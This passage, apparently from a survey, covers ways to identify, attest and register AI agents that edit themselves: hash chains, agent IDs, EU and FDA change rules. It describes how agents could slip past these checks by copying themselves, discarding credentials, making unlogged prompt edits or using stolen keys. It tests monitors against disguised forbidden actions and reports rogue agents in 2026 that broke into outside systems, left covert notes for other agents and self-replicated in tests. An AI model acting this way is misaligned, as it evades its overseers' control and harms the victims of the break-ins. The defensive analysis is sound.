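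In tests of the design on 100 upgrades of a simulated robot arm, the hash was the same at all 400 recorded transitions. When the hash included version numbers, every upgrade produced three different hashes: one before the trial, one during it and one after adoption. The software also restored the old version in all 50 upgrades that were deliberately crashed partway through.

A hash changes only when the data it covers changes, so the 400 matches were certain unless the code had a bug. Qin and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that the comparison shows how much the choice of fields matters. The comparison does show that, but it can't show that they chose the right fields. The crash test is a reason for caution, because without the code that restores the old version, the trial version stayed active in all 50 runs, and the identity hash would not have revealed it.

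They also acknowledge that a later version of "grasp" could use much more force under the same identifier. The company's agent could likewise rewrite its "search" tool to upload every file it finds, and the hash would still match. The scheme is therefore only as good as the separate tests each new version must pass.

### Fixing the limits of an agent's authority

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hashes a contract instead of the agent's software. The contract sets out the agent's purpose, prohibitions, maximum authority and capabilities, the structure of its memory, the bodies it may run in, who may update it and how others will audit it. The agent can learn and add skills as long as their effects stay within the contract. The system logs these changes, but the hash stays the same. Any change that would widen the agent's authority needs the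 operator's signature and produces a new hash.

A robot may learn that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip objects there more gently. If it generalises this into a rule that it may override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain, it has given itself new authority. The scheme should stop the robot from acting on that rule until the operator signs it, even though the robot learned the rule in the same way as it learned to grip gently.

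A monitor outside the model enforces the contract by checking the effect of every proposed action. Qin and colleagues tested four monitors on 32 attacks that disguised forbidden actions, for example by reaching a protected file through another path.

| What the monitor checks | Attacks wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| The name of the action | 24 of 32 |
| Suspicious text in the action | 16 of 32 |
| File paths, without running the action | 8 of 32 |
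| What the action actually touches when it runs | 0 of 32 |

The best monitor's perfect result is less impressive because one family of attacks had defeated the simpler monitors before this one was built, so its designers knew what it had to catch. The monitor also worked with a restricted set of actions. Qin and colleagues note that no monitor can determine the effect of every possible program, a limit closely related to Cohen's. This is a serious problem for mini-SWE-agent, which can run any bash command.

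The operator also has to sign when a new supplier provides the model. But a supplier can replace the model without changing its name, and if nobody notices, nobody will ask for a signature. A behavioural test can reveal the replacement only if the old and new models answer its questions differently. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 24 questions about what an agent should be allowed to do, and the two models gave identical answers. This was partly because the questions, unlike CAPTA's, had answers that any capable model would prefer.

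The same researchers built AEROS, a robot-control system that implements the contract's other procedures, but the monitor in this test was separate from it. They know of no experiment that has taken one agent through all the stages.

### Identity, memory and body

Zhao and Zhao's benchmark tested whether agents can describe their assigned identity. Their companion paper, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), proposes that three things must continue for an agent to remain the same agent: an identity record $I$, a memory $M$ and a body $B$, which consists of the agent's own code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. The model, machine and chat app are replaceable, as is the product that runs the model and its tools, such as Codex or Claude Code.

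If $v$ stands for the version of each part, a simple move to another model or machine has to satisfy

$$v_I(t+1) = v_I(t), \qquad v_M(t) \preceq v_M(t+1), \qquad v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the new memory continues from the old one, possibly with additions. In full, there are six conditions:

1. The identity record and its lineage stay the same unless an authorised person approves an update.
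2. The memory and unfinished work carry over, and nobody silently resets them.
3. The body stays at the same version unless its owner separately records a change.
4. At most one running copy has the authority to continue as the agent.
5. If the move adds or removes an ability, the system reports this openly and doesn't treat it as a change of identity.
6. The names of the surrounding software don't replace the agent's own name.

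The last condition responds to a problem from the earlier benchmark, in which most agents described themselves using their software's label.

In this scheme, an approved edit to the body, including one the agent makes itself, creates a new version in the same lineage. Changing the model doesn't create a new version. Copies need more care because a copied folder contains the same identity record as the original. Zhao and Zhao distinguish a replica, which shares the original's lineage but needs authorisation to act as its sole successor, from a descendant, which has its own governance, private memory and identity.

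To enforce the fourth condition, each authorised copy has a generation number. Before a move, the software stops the old copy, blocks it from restarting and records the state of its memory and tasks. The new copy starts with a higher number only after passing checks, and guarded operations reject any process that still has an old number. This works only for copies that go through the checks. Zhao and Zhao explicitly exclude a detached copy with its own working credentials. Only the services that accept those credentials can shut out such a copy.

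Researchers moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex to Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity record, memory, body version and 22 past task numbers. In a more controlled study, agents began a small arithmetic task in Codex, finished it in another system, Muse, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt. In a separate trial, the researchers killed the process partway through the task. A new process finished it, and the system rejected a late reply meant for the old process.

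These tests show that the bookkeeping works in simple cases with a person supervising. None of them changed an agent's body during a move or involved a copy that kept running after being told to stop, so the evidence is weakest for agents that modify or copy themselves.

### Attesting an agent that keeps changing

An attestation taken at launch is out of date once the agent edits a measured file. One remedy is to measure the agent again after every change. *Governable Individuals* cites a November 2025 Internet-Draft by Jiang and Wang that takes this approach, but objects that evidence of an agent's current state doesn't show that it is the same agent as before.

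The company could fix this by putting each new attestation into a hash chain. A bank could then check which software is running now and follow the records back to the version it approved. This works only if the agent cannot write to the chain directly and something outside its control takes a new measurement whenever a file changes. The prompt could be measured at each restart, because the program reads it only then. A script that the agent writes and runs within seconds is harder to measure, because the measurement has to happen before the script runs.

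### Two proposals for chained records

Two Internet-Drafts propose formats for such chains. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Both are individual proposals by one author, and neither is a standard.

Reilly (2026), in *Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents*, wants to record the feedback that shapes an agent after deployment. Each record describes the situation, what the agent did, the result and who was responsible for it. In one example, an operator gives an agent bad ratings for referring problems to a human. Over a week, the agent receives 41 penalties and only three rewards for doing so. Each bad rating may be defensible, but together they could teach the agent to stop asking for help, and a log of its outputs alone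 wouldn't show why.

The draft also requires a record whenever an agent modifies its prompts, skills or memory. Its rules for copies are clearer than the other draft's. A copy starts a new chain whose first record contains the last hash of the parent's chain. If an operator restores an agent from a backup, the new chain must link to the parent's record from the time of the backup, not to its latest one. For the company's agent, a copy made after record 3 would start from 19fa, while an agent restored from a backup taken after record 2 would start from b204. An investigator could see from this that the restored agent never had the editing script.

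Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes a chain of actions for agents that communicate through the Agent Transfer Protocol, which Hood also designed. An agent's permanent identifier is the hash of a signed founding document that names its owner:

$$\text{Agent-ID} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{founding document})$$

Every response comes with a signed record that contains the hash of the agent's previous record. If the action depended on another agent, the record also links to that agent's chain, so an investigator can follow a task across several agents. An agent gets a new founding document and identifier when its owner changes, but not when its code is edited. The draft's list of record fields doesn't include a hash of the current prompt, code or model. Investigators can therefore use the chain to establish which registered agent acted and on whose authority, but not which prompt, code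 or model it was using at the time.

The agent's own side signs these action records. Hood's draft *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* proposes a separate public log, AGTP-LOG, that records when identities are created, suspended and revoked. The organisation that issued the founding document signs the entries, so an agent can't forge or remove them. The log does not record ordinary edits to a prompt or tool.

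Neither draft on chained records reports test results. Reilly's is a first version, dated 26 July 2026, and expires on 27 January 2027. Hood's chain draft is in its third version, dated 1 June 2026, with an expiry date of 3 December. The companion log draft had an expiry date of 27 November. An author can revive an expired draft by submitting a new version, so these dates don't show that Hood has abandoned the proposal. But a company that adopted either format today would be relying on one person's design, which could still change.

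### One agent under six schemes

Suppose the company's agent edits its prompt, adds a tool with a new name, switches to another provider's model and copies itself to a second machine. The table shows what each scheme would report if the company followed that scheme's rules. BAID stands for Binding Agent ID, and "persistent agent" refers to Zhao and Zhao's design.

| Scheme | Prompt edit | New tool | Model swap | Copy |
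|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAID | New identifier if the program or settings include the prompt | New identifier if the tool is part of the program, but not if it is a separate script | Usually the same identifier; the proof shows which server replied | Same identifier for both |
| ICAN-Deploy | New hash | New hash | Same hash, unless a hashed policy names the model | Same hash for both |
| Governable individual | Same hash if its authority doesn't widen | Same hash if the effects stay within the contract | New hash, after the operator signs | Same hash for both; a new body needs a signature |
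| Persistent agent | Same agent, new body version | Same agent, new body version | Same agent, same body version | Shared lineage, but only one authorised successor |
| CBPI | Same chain, new record | Same chain, new record | No record type specifically for this | New chain, linked to the old one |
| AGTP chain | Same Agent-ID | Same Agent-ID | Same Agent-ID | Same Agent-ID for both, if the copy has the key |

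The schemes treat even a prompt edit differently because they identify different things. BAID and ICAN-Deploy detect that an approved configuration has changed, while the persistent agent and the two chains preserve a link to the agent's past. The company could do both by giving the agent a permanent name, hashing every version separately and linking the hashes in a chain. The bank could then accept a new version because it comes from an approved one, or insist on testing it again.

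Only two designs, CBPI and the one by Zhao and Zhao, have specific rules for copies, and both depend on someone declaring the copy. If the company's agent copies its folder to a second machine without declaring it, that machine starts with valid files and perhaps a valid key.

### Stolen and copied keys

A signing key kept in the agent's folder is easy to steal, and Hood acknowledges that the AGTP chain gives no protection if that happens. The organisation that issued the identity can revoke it, but the draft treats records from before the revocation as valid. A thief who uses the key on Monday will therefore leave records that appear valid if the company doesn't discover the theft until Thursday.

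BAID is stronger against a thief who has only the agent's key, because altered code fails the proof. Theft of the owner's key is more dangerous. The updateAgent() function checks that the request comes from the owner, so a thief with that key could apparently register altered code as an official update and then correctly prove that the agent is running it. The update would stay visible on the blockchain, where the owner could find it. The contract in *Governable Individuals* has the same weakness, because whoever holds the operator's key can widen the agent's authority.

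Some chips can sign data without releasing the private key. With such a chip, copying an agent's folder wouldn't copy its key, so the copy couldn't sign as the original. But the original agent could still use the chip to sign something harmful. Reilly recommends separate keys for separate kinds of feedback, so that someone who steals the key for rating the quality of an agent's answers can't also train the agent to avoid oversight.

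A hash chain can also expose a copied key. If both copies are used to continue the company's chain after record 3, two different fourth records will contain 19fa. Anyone who sees both records will know that the chain has split. A website that sees only one of them can't detect the split, so the websites would have to compare records or send them to a shared log.

### Changes that the record leaves out

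Each scheme can miss changes to the parts of an agent it doesn't cover. ICAN-Deploy's hash doesn't include stored memories, for example, and Tallam's experiments suggest that memory can keep an agent's behaviour changed after its original prompt is restored. BAID does better within a single run because each proof includes a hash of the agent's state so far. None of the schemes can hash the weights of a model that a provider keeps on its own servers, so at best they can record the model name the provider gives.

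A valid chain doesn't prove that the record is complete either. If the agent edits its prompt through a route that the logging program doesn't monitor, the chain will still be valid, with no gap to show that a record is missing. Reilly calls completeness the weakest property of the design and suggests treating any unexplained change in behaviour as possible evidence of an unmonitored route.

Behavioural methods can help here if the company has reference samples from the last recorded version. If the agent's behaviour changes sharply while the chain shows no edits, the company should check whether a record is missing or the provider has replaced the model. A recorded change of model can also explain a shift in behaviour that would otherwise look suspicious.

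### Accurate records of harmful changes

A valid chain does not show that the agent is safe, and Reilly's verification procedure treats validity and safety as separate questions. If a hash or signature is wrong, the verifier must treat the chain as untrustworthy. If the hashes and signatures are right but the records show feedback from someone who broke the declared rules, the chain has worked as intended and the verifier should report the problem.

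Harm can also come from a series of changes that each look acceptable. The company might approve ten small prompt edits that gradually lead its agent to stop asking for help. A chain would preserve all ten edits and record who approved each one, but someone would still have to read them together. To catch slow changes, Reilly recommends measuring behaviour against a fixed baseline. For the company, this could mean comparing each version with the first.

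Requiring more signatures may not help. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues warn that an operator who has to sign too often will start approving requests without thinking. They suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits agreed in advance. For the company's agent, a sensible version might let it add scripts that only read files, but require a person to approve any script that can send data over the network. This would again depend on a monitor that can determine what a script really does.

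### Agents that stop signing

The copy on the second machine can avoid all of these checks by discarding its credentials and not signing anything. Under Hood's draft, services refuse requests from agents they can't identify, but an agent can go to services that don't follow the draft. Whether enough services follow it depends on who issues identifiers and who requires them, which no signature scheme can determine.

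The old chain can still help an investigator who later gets access to the second machine. The copy may have rewritten its prompt but kept the editing script from record 3. If the company stored only one hash for the whole folder, the changed prompt would make the folder fail to match. If it stored a separate hash for each file, the script would still match, and any matching files that exist nowhere else would link the copy to the company's agent. This would show where the files came from, but not when the copy left or who started it, unless the chain also recorded the copying.

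## Agent IDs and registers in governance

A signed identifier is of little use unless somebody issues it and services request it. Number plates work because the state keeps a register of cars and the police check plates against it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed similar systems for AI agents, and by late 2026 several governments had started work on them. But an agent that rewrites itself is harder to register than a car, because its register entry may describe a version that no longer exists.

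### Agent cards and instance IDs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs. The identifier could be a watermark in an image or an extra line of data in a request to a website. It might show only that an agent was involved, or it might lead to an agent card describing the specific agent. The card could cover the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents, and the agent's own goal, tools and permissions. It could also name the parties involved, from the user to the company that supplies the computing power.

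The deployer (the organisation that runs the agent for its users) would attach the identifier, because it already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. The software company's bug-fixing agent doesn't fit this arrangement well, because its model provider sees every prompt and reply but not the rest of the folder. The company sees the whole folder, but it would be vouching for its own agent.

The paper suggests that activity logs could record changes such as updated weights, and that investigators may need to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work. It has no rule for when an edit makes a card out of date.

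In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the identifier further. Each ID has a unique string and a set of attributes. Half of the string identifies the system (the model and the software that runs it), and the other half identifies the instance (roughly one chat session with one user). Deployers would initially link each ID to the system's documentation, an incident database, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

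This paper does have rules for several kinds of change:

| What happens | What the deployer does with the ID |
|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session | Keeps the same ID |
| A user regenerates a reply and continues both versions | Issues two new IDs, linked to the original |
| A user combines several instances | Issues a new ID, linked to each of them |
| A user fine-tunes the model | Issues a new system ID, linked to the old one |
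| The deployer replaces the model | Issues a new system ID |

None of these rules covers an agent that edits its prompt or writes a tool. The paper lists the system prompt and external memory among the possible attributes, so an edit could change what the ID contains without changing the ID string. A footnote suggests a more useful approach for self-modifying agents, in which an identifier could refer to an instance only as it operated between two points in time. An investigator could then ask about the company's agent as it was on a given afternoon.

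The links between ancestors and descendants work only if the deployer notices the copying. Chan and colleagues point out that a user could break a link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The company's agent would break one in much the same way by copying its folder to a second machine.

Attributes also go out of date. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, its public safety documentation. Since a large company fell behind on a model that changed a few times a year, nobody is likely to keep a card up to date by hand for an agent that changes every day.

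### Certificates and delegated authority

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated three functions that the earlier papers had mostly treated together. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. Certification attaches claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. The agent ID identifies the instance and can hold both the identity binding and the certified claims.

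Self-modification is mainly a problem for the certificates. The paper leaves open when to revoke one, and notes that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become less reliable the longer the agent runs. A certified list of tools is wrong as soon as the agent writes a new tool, but a claim about something the agent can't edit, such as the spending limit on its bank account, would stay accurate for longer.

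A certificate's reliability also depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. An agent register that accepted operators' own descriptions could attract dishonest operators in the same way.

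South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, approached the problem through permission. They extended OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people use one account to log in to many websites:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a signed piece of data) with information about the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets a token of its own. A company that sells agents could do this automatically.
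3. The user signs a delegation token that states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It contains a reference to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.
4. The agent shows the tokens to a service, which checks them before granting access.

If an agent's token lists its tools, adding a tool makes the list wrong. Correcting the list changes the token's hash, so the user has to sign a new delegation. If the token contains only a name, the old delegation still covers the agent after it changes, until the delegation expires or the user revokes it. The user could issue delegations that last only a day, but frequent requests lead to careless approvals, as South and colleagues warn.

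The four proposals compare as follows:

| | *Visibility into AI Agents* | *IDs for AI Systems* | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | *Authenticated Delegation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | An agent, or only the presence of one | One instance | An instance and the person or company behind it | The user, the agent and the permission between them |
| Who issues the ID | The deployer | The deployer | Left open; users, deployers or auditors can make the claims | An identity provider; the user signs the delegation |
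| Who checks it | Services, regulators and other agents | Services, users and other agents | Anyone who deals with the agent | The service |
| Without one | A service may refuse the request | Slower access, but seldom a refusal | The other party may refuse to deal | No access on the user's behalf |
| When the agent changes | Logs may record it | New system ID for a new or fine-tuned model | Revocation of certificates is an open question | New delegation if the agent's token changes |

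### From IDs to registers

An agent carries its ID with it, while a register is a list kept by someone else. The difference matters most when the operator is absent. For example, if a company shut down its server but forgot about a copy of its agent on a second machine, a register could still show whose agent it was.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should have to register before taking part in the economy, as companies and ships do. Each agent's entry would link it to a legal person and to machine-readable documents setting out its authority. Software at each organisation's boundary would check these documents before the agent acted. The design relies on protocols that a company, Nooriam, developed and maintains, and Nooriam could benefit if governments adopted the design. The paper lists testing the design in practice among its open questions.

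One proposal is to register an agent when it is created, because a later entry can't show who authorised its earlier actions. For military systems, the entry would record whether the model is fixed or changes in tracked versions, and an unauthorised learning update would trigger revocation. A similar rule for a company's agent could allow edits to its notes but suspend its entry if it retrained or replaced its model.

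The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration, which Blycha and colleagues summarise. The basic level gives the agent a unique identifier. The standard level records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and offers legal protections in return. The full level adds a surety bond, which is money set aside against possible harm, and a procedure for disputes. The legal protections give operators a reason to register, whereas earlier ID proposals mostly rely on pressure from services and governments. An agent that changed its own function would no longer match its standard entry, but one that only improved its file editor still would.

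### Where things stood in late 2026

No digital identity framework then in force covered AI agents, according to Blycha and colleagues. The closest legal requirement was the European Union's database of high-risk AI systems. Under the EU AI Act, providers of systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control have to register themselves and the system before putting it on the market. They have to do so even if they consider a system for one of these uses exempt from the high-risk rules. The database doesn't list running instances, and it normally wouldn't include a bug-fixing agent.

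The Cyberspace Administration of China runs an algorithm filing system (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*). China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require certain providers to file details of their service within ten working days of launch, and to report changes to those details within ten working days. Each filing describes the provider and its algorithm, so this system too is a register of services and not of individual agents.

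Other countries were still preparing. In October 2026, Vietnam's National Assembly received a draft law that would give software and digital services an electronic identity linked to their owner's. Blycha and colleagues also report that Estonia was testing ID codes for agents. The United States had no comparable register. Its Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary early government access to some frontier models but expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

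In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a defence conference that the government needed a common identity system covering AI agents as well as people and devices. He said that no such system existed across agencies and that his office planned to start pilots that autumn. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), which relays a report by Breaking Defense, likens the idea to a digital birth certificate. The comparison works well for lineage, since a birth certificate records an origin that never changes, but such a record gives little information about how an agent has changed since.

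Technical standards were also at an early stage. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in 2026. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, the drafts by Hood and Reilly were still individual proposals. Companies can already build on the task force's work on OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account, and on identifying running programs. Blycha and colleagues object that such protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

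### When a change makes a new system

Regulators already have to decide when an altered product needs a new approval. The EU AI Act does this through the idea of a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines it as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose:

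$$\text{substantial} = \text{unplanned} \,\land\, (\text{affects compliance} \,\lor\, \text{changes the purpose})$$

Under the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, and the recitals state that it should count as a new AI system. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

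The definition refers to compliance being "affected", not reduced, so, read literally, an unplanned edit that made a system much more accurate could still be substantial. It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent edits itself. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system counts as its new provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a hiring firm runs an agent that rewrites its own instructions, the original provider could blame the firm for letting it run, and the firm could blame the provider for building an agent that does this.

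The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance allows for automatic updates but recommends that modifications be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate.

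### An agent that edits its prompt every day

The company's bug-fixing agent is neither a high-risk system nor a medical device, so neither test applies to it directly. Suppose instead that one agent filters job applications in the EU, another looks for signs of disease in X-rays in the United States, and both edit their prompts every night.

| Kind of edit | Hiring agent, EU test | X-ray agent, FDA test |
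|---|---|---|
| Changes the layout of its reports | Probably not substantial, if people can still check its work | Probably no new authorisation |
| Changes how it weighs evidence | Substantial if it affects accuracy or another requirement, unless the provider planned for it | Allowed if the plan covers this kind of edit and the new version passes its tests |
| Takes on a new task | Substantial, because the purpose changes | Outside the plan, so probably a new authorisation |

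Both tests depend on whether someone described the change beforehand, not on how often the agent edits itself. Nobody can list the exact wording of next month's prompts, and a plan that allowed any edit that seemed helpful would be too vague to validate. But the provider could restrict edits to certain parts of the prompt and require every new version to pass a fixed evaluation before use.

Daily editing gives bad versions many more chances to pass that test than occasional updates do. Suppose the approved version of the hiring agent makes errors on 5% of applications, and the plan accepts any new version with at most 30 errors on 500 test cases, or 6%. A version with a true error rate of 7% would still pass about one time in five. If the agent proposed ten such versions and each was tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passed would be about 90%. With 5,000 cases and the same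 6% limit, a single such version would pass only about 0.3% of the time.

The plan must also compare each version with the approved one, because small daily rises in the error rate, like small changes in habits, can add up.

### Three rules for issuing a new ID

A register could give an agent a new ID after every change, after material changes only, or after changes outside an approved range. Suppose an agent edits its prompt 365 times in a year. Twenty of the edits matter to the people who rely on it, and four of those fall outside a range that its operator agreed in advance. The agent would get 365 new IDs under the first rule, 20 under the second, and 4 under the third.

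| Rule | New IDs in a year | How somebody decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 365 | A program compares hashes | Each ID has a history of one day |
| Material changes only | 20 | A person or program judges all 365 edits | The operator has a reason to call an edit minor |
| Changes outside an approved range | 4 | A program tests each edit against the range | Somebody has to define the range, and may define it badly |

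Issuing a new ID every time an agent changes is the easiest rule to apply but the least useful to a bank. If an agent mishandled a payment on Monday and then changed its own prompt, the bank would see an unfamiliar agent with a clean record on Tuesday, unless someone had linked the two IDs.

The rule for material changes preserves the agent's history better, but it depends on judgement. The fine-tuning rule in *IDs for AI Systems* avoids much of that judgement by assigning a new system ID after any fine-tuning. This rule is clear, but it is a poor measure of a change's importance, because fine-tuning might barely affect how an agent behaves, while one new sentence in its prompt could stop it from asking for approval.

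The approved range works best for an agent that changes constantly, if the operator can test the edits automatically. Even then, one ID could cover months of different behaviour, so an investigator looking into a bad decision on 14 March also needs the prompt from that day.

The underlying difficulty is that a single ID has to serve as both a name and an approval. US medical device rules already partly separate the two. A maker assigns a new device identifier when a change produces a new version or model, but the change doesn't necessarily need a new authorisation. An agent register could go further by giving each agent a permanent name, a record of every version, and an approval that lapses when an edit falls outside the range. In the example, the agent would keep one ID, go through 365 versions and need a new approval four times.

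### Privacy and targeting

An ID can expose a user even if it doesn't contain a name. *IDs for AI Systems* compares the risk to cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Services could record the IDs they encounter and build a profile of each user, and a government could force a deployer to reveal the user behind an ID. Self-modification increases the risk because an agent that learns about its user may write what it learns into its prompt. A public history of its versions could then expose a detailed record of that person's life.

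Most of this information doesn't need to be public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. South and colleagues recommend credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs. A register could also store hashes of prompts while the operator keeps the prompts.

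The trade-off between privacy and tracking is harder to avoid. Giving an agent a different ID for every service would solve the privacy problem in Flanagan's example of the flight and the job search. But it would also prevent the services from noticing that the same faulty agent had caused trouble for several of them. Only the intermediary could link the incidents, which would give it considerable power and make it an attractive target for hackers.

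Attackers could also use IDs to choose victims. If a log showed that a certain agent often moved large sums, they could plant malicious instructions on the websites it visits. CAPTA could often reveal an agent's model without an ID, but a lasting ID may help an attacker find out whose agent it is. IDs that expire quickly would reduce this risk, but the register would still need to be able to link them.

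### Cost and concentration of power

Companies already struggle to manage the identities they have. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, businesses have more than 80 machine identities, including access keys, automated accounts and agents, for every human one. Registering every short-lived agent would add to that work, and re-approving each one after an edit would add far more.

The burden would fall hardest on people who run their own agents. If banks and shops accepted only agents from well-known deployers, these people would have to switch to one of those deployers. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that this could strengthen a few large companies, which might also monitor their customers more than necessary.

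Both 2024 papers point to Let's Encrypt as a possible answer. This non-profit organisation issues free website certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections normal. It shows that IDs could be cheap, but it only checks that an applicant controls a web address, which a program can do in seconds. Judging whether an agent will behave safely after its next edit is much harder. A sensible register would therefore make basic IDs free and reserve expensive checks for agents that can do serious damage, for example by moving large sums of money.

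### What an ID says about intent

A valid ID doesn't show that an agent means well. A registered agent can pursue a harmful goal, and an agent with a well-meaning operator can read a malicious instruction on a website and start working for somebody else while its ID stays valid.

*IDs for AI Systems* suggests, as a partial remedy for hijacked agents, that a trusted third party could check an agent's recent history for malicious instructions and add a certificate to its ID. But the checker would see everything the agent had done for its user. The certificate would also cover only the past, so a malicious page could hijack the agent a minute after the check.

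A better response is to rely less on predicting what the agent will do. South and colleagues recommend fixed limits on the files, accounts and services it can reach, because these hold even if somebody tricks the agent. The register would then record who set the limits and who answers for any harm. Limiting access is a more modest aim than judging intent, but an agent can't get around the limits by rewriting its prompt unless it can also change the limits.

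### Operators who never register

The people most likely to misuse agents have the least reason to register them, and some agents, such as copies a model makes of itself, may have no operator to do so. Blycha and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy.

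The usual reply is that services can do the enforcing. An unregistered agent may run freely on its own machine, but it still needs other people's services to move money or rent computing power. How well this works depends on how many honest agents have IDs. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a bank, 100 of them are malicious, and none of the malicious ones has an ID:

| Share of honest agents with an ID | Honest agents without one | Malicious share of agents without one |
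|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 95% | 495 | 17% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |

At 50% adoption, the bank can infer almost nothing from a missing ID, and refusing every agent without one would mainly hurt honest customers. Even at 99% adoption, half of the agents without an ID would be harmless. This supports the advice in *IDs for AI Systems* to slow unidentified agents down but still let them in, and to require an ID only for actions such as large payments.

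The table also assumes that malicious agents don't get IDs, and stricter checks would give their operators more reason to avoid them. An operator could steal an ID, borrow one or make its agent pass for a human visitor. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because investigators who trusted a stolen one could accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong.

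## Tracing unregistered agents after an incident

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The victims had no register to look the agents up in, so investigators had to work out whose they were from accounts, logs and other traces. Some investigators had records of every action, while others had only public information.

### Forty-eight hours with public records

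Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, report on a weekend's work in late September by their team at the firm Asymmetric Security. The team spent 48 hours on activity between March and September that earlier reports had attributed to OpenAI agents. It used only publicly available data, which came mainly from three places:

- **A link-scanning service.** It opens links that people submit and publishes a searchable report on each one, with the page's title, a picture of the page and the addresses that the browser contacted. The agents had used the service as a go-between, so its reports recorded some of their requests and results.
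- **A web archive.** It held dated copies of requests to several websites.
- **A wiki.** On 21 June, a user called ResearchHelperY asked there for exact Australian prescription figures for parts of the state of Victoria. An administrator later deleted the page, but another site had kept a copy.

The best link between these traces is the task. The wiki message was a request for Australian Institute of Health and Welfare data on government-subsidised medicines. One scan report shows a program reading a spreadsheet of monthly prescriptions under the same subsidy scheme. The program read it from what the team understood to be the institute's pre-production system, a version of a website used for testing before release. Two unrelated visitors could want such figures, but they would be less likely to want them in the same few weeks and go to such trouble to get them.

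Other traces are harder to connect. The team found similar requests to pre-production systems at the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, a health research institute and a site with US university statistics. It also found probes of a climate data site and a US Department of Education database. In the archive, the education requests date from 17 June and the climate ones from 19 June, two days before the wiki message, but the UNCTAD request dates from 23 April. The traces share a method, and some are close in time. Majid and colleagues concluded that the agents had probably started with ordinary research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation.

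### What pointed to OpenAI

Asymmetric's team began with OpenAI as the reported source, so it didn't have to find a suspect. The most direct public statement came from the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The access took place in June, and Albanese called the delay in notifying the government unacceptable, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reported on 24 September. His complaint suggests that the government learned of the access from someone else, not from its own monitoring.

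The traces are consistent with OpenAI's agents, but they could also have come from another developer's. In an August 2026 technical report on a different incident, OpenAI describes agents that also used public web services as go-betweens. It also describes an agent that needed a missing file during training in May and left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The wiki message of 21 June is a similar request, made in public. But another developer's agent might well leave such a request when it can't get a file, and nobody has measured how common this behavior is. A username such as ResearchHelperY doesn't identify the developer either.

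Outsiders can find agent activity that a developer has not disclosed. In September, iTnews' *OpenAI rogue agent activity wider-ranging than disclosed* reported that researchers had found at least ten more sites the agents used for unauthorised communication.

### What the public records couldn't settle

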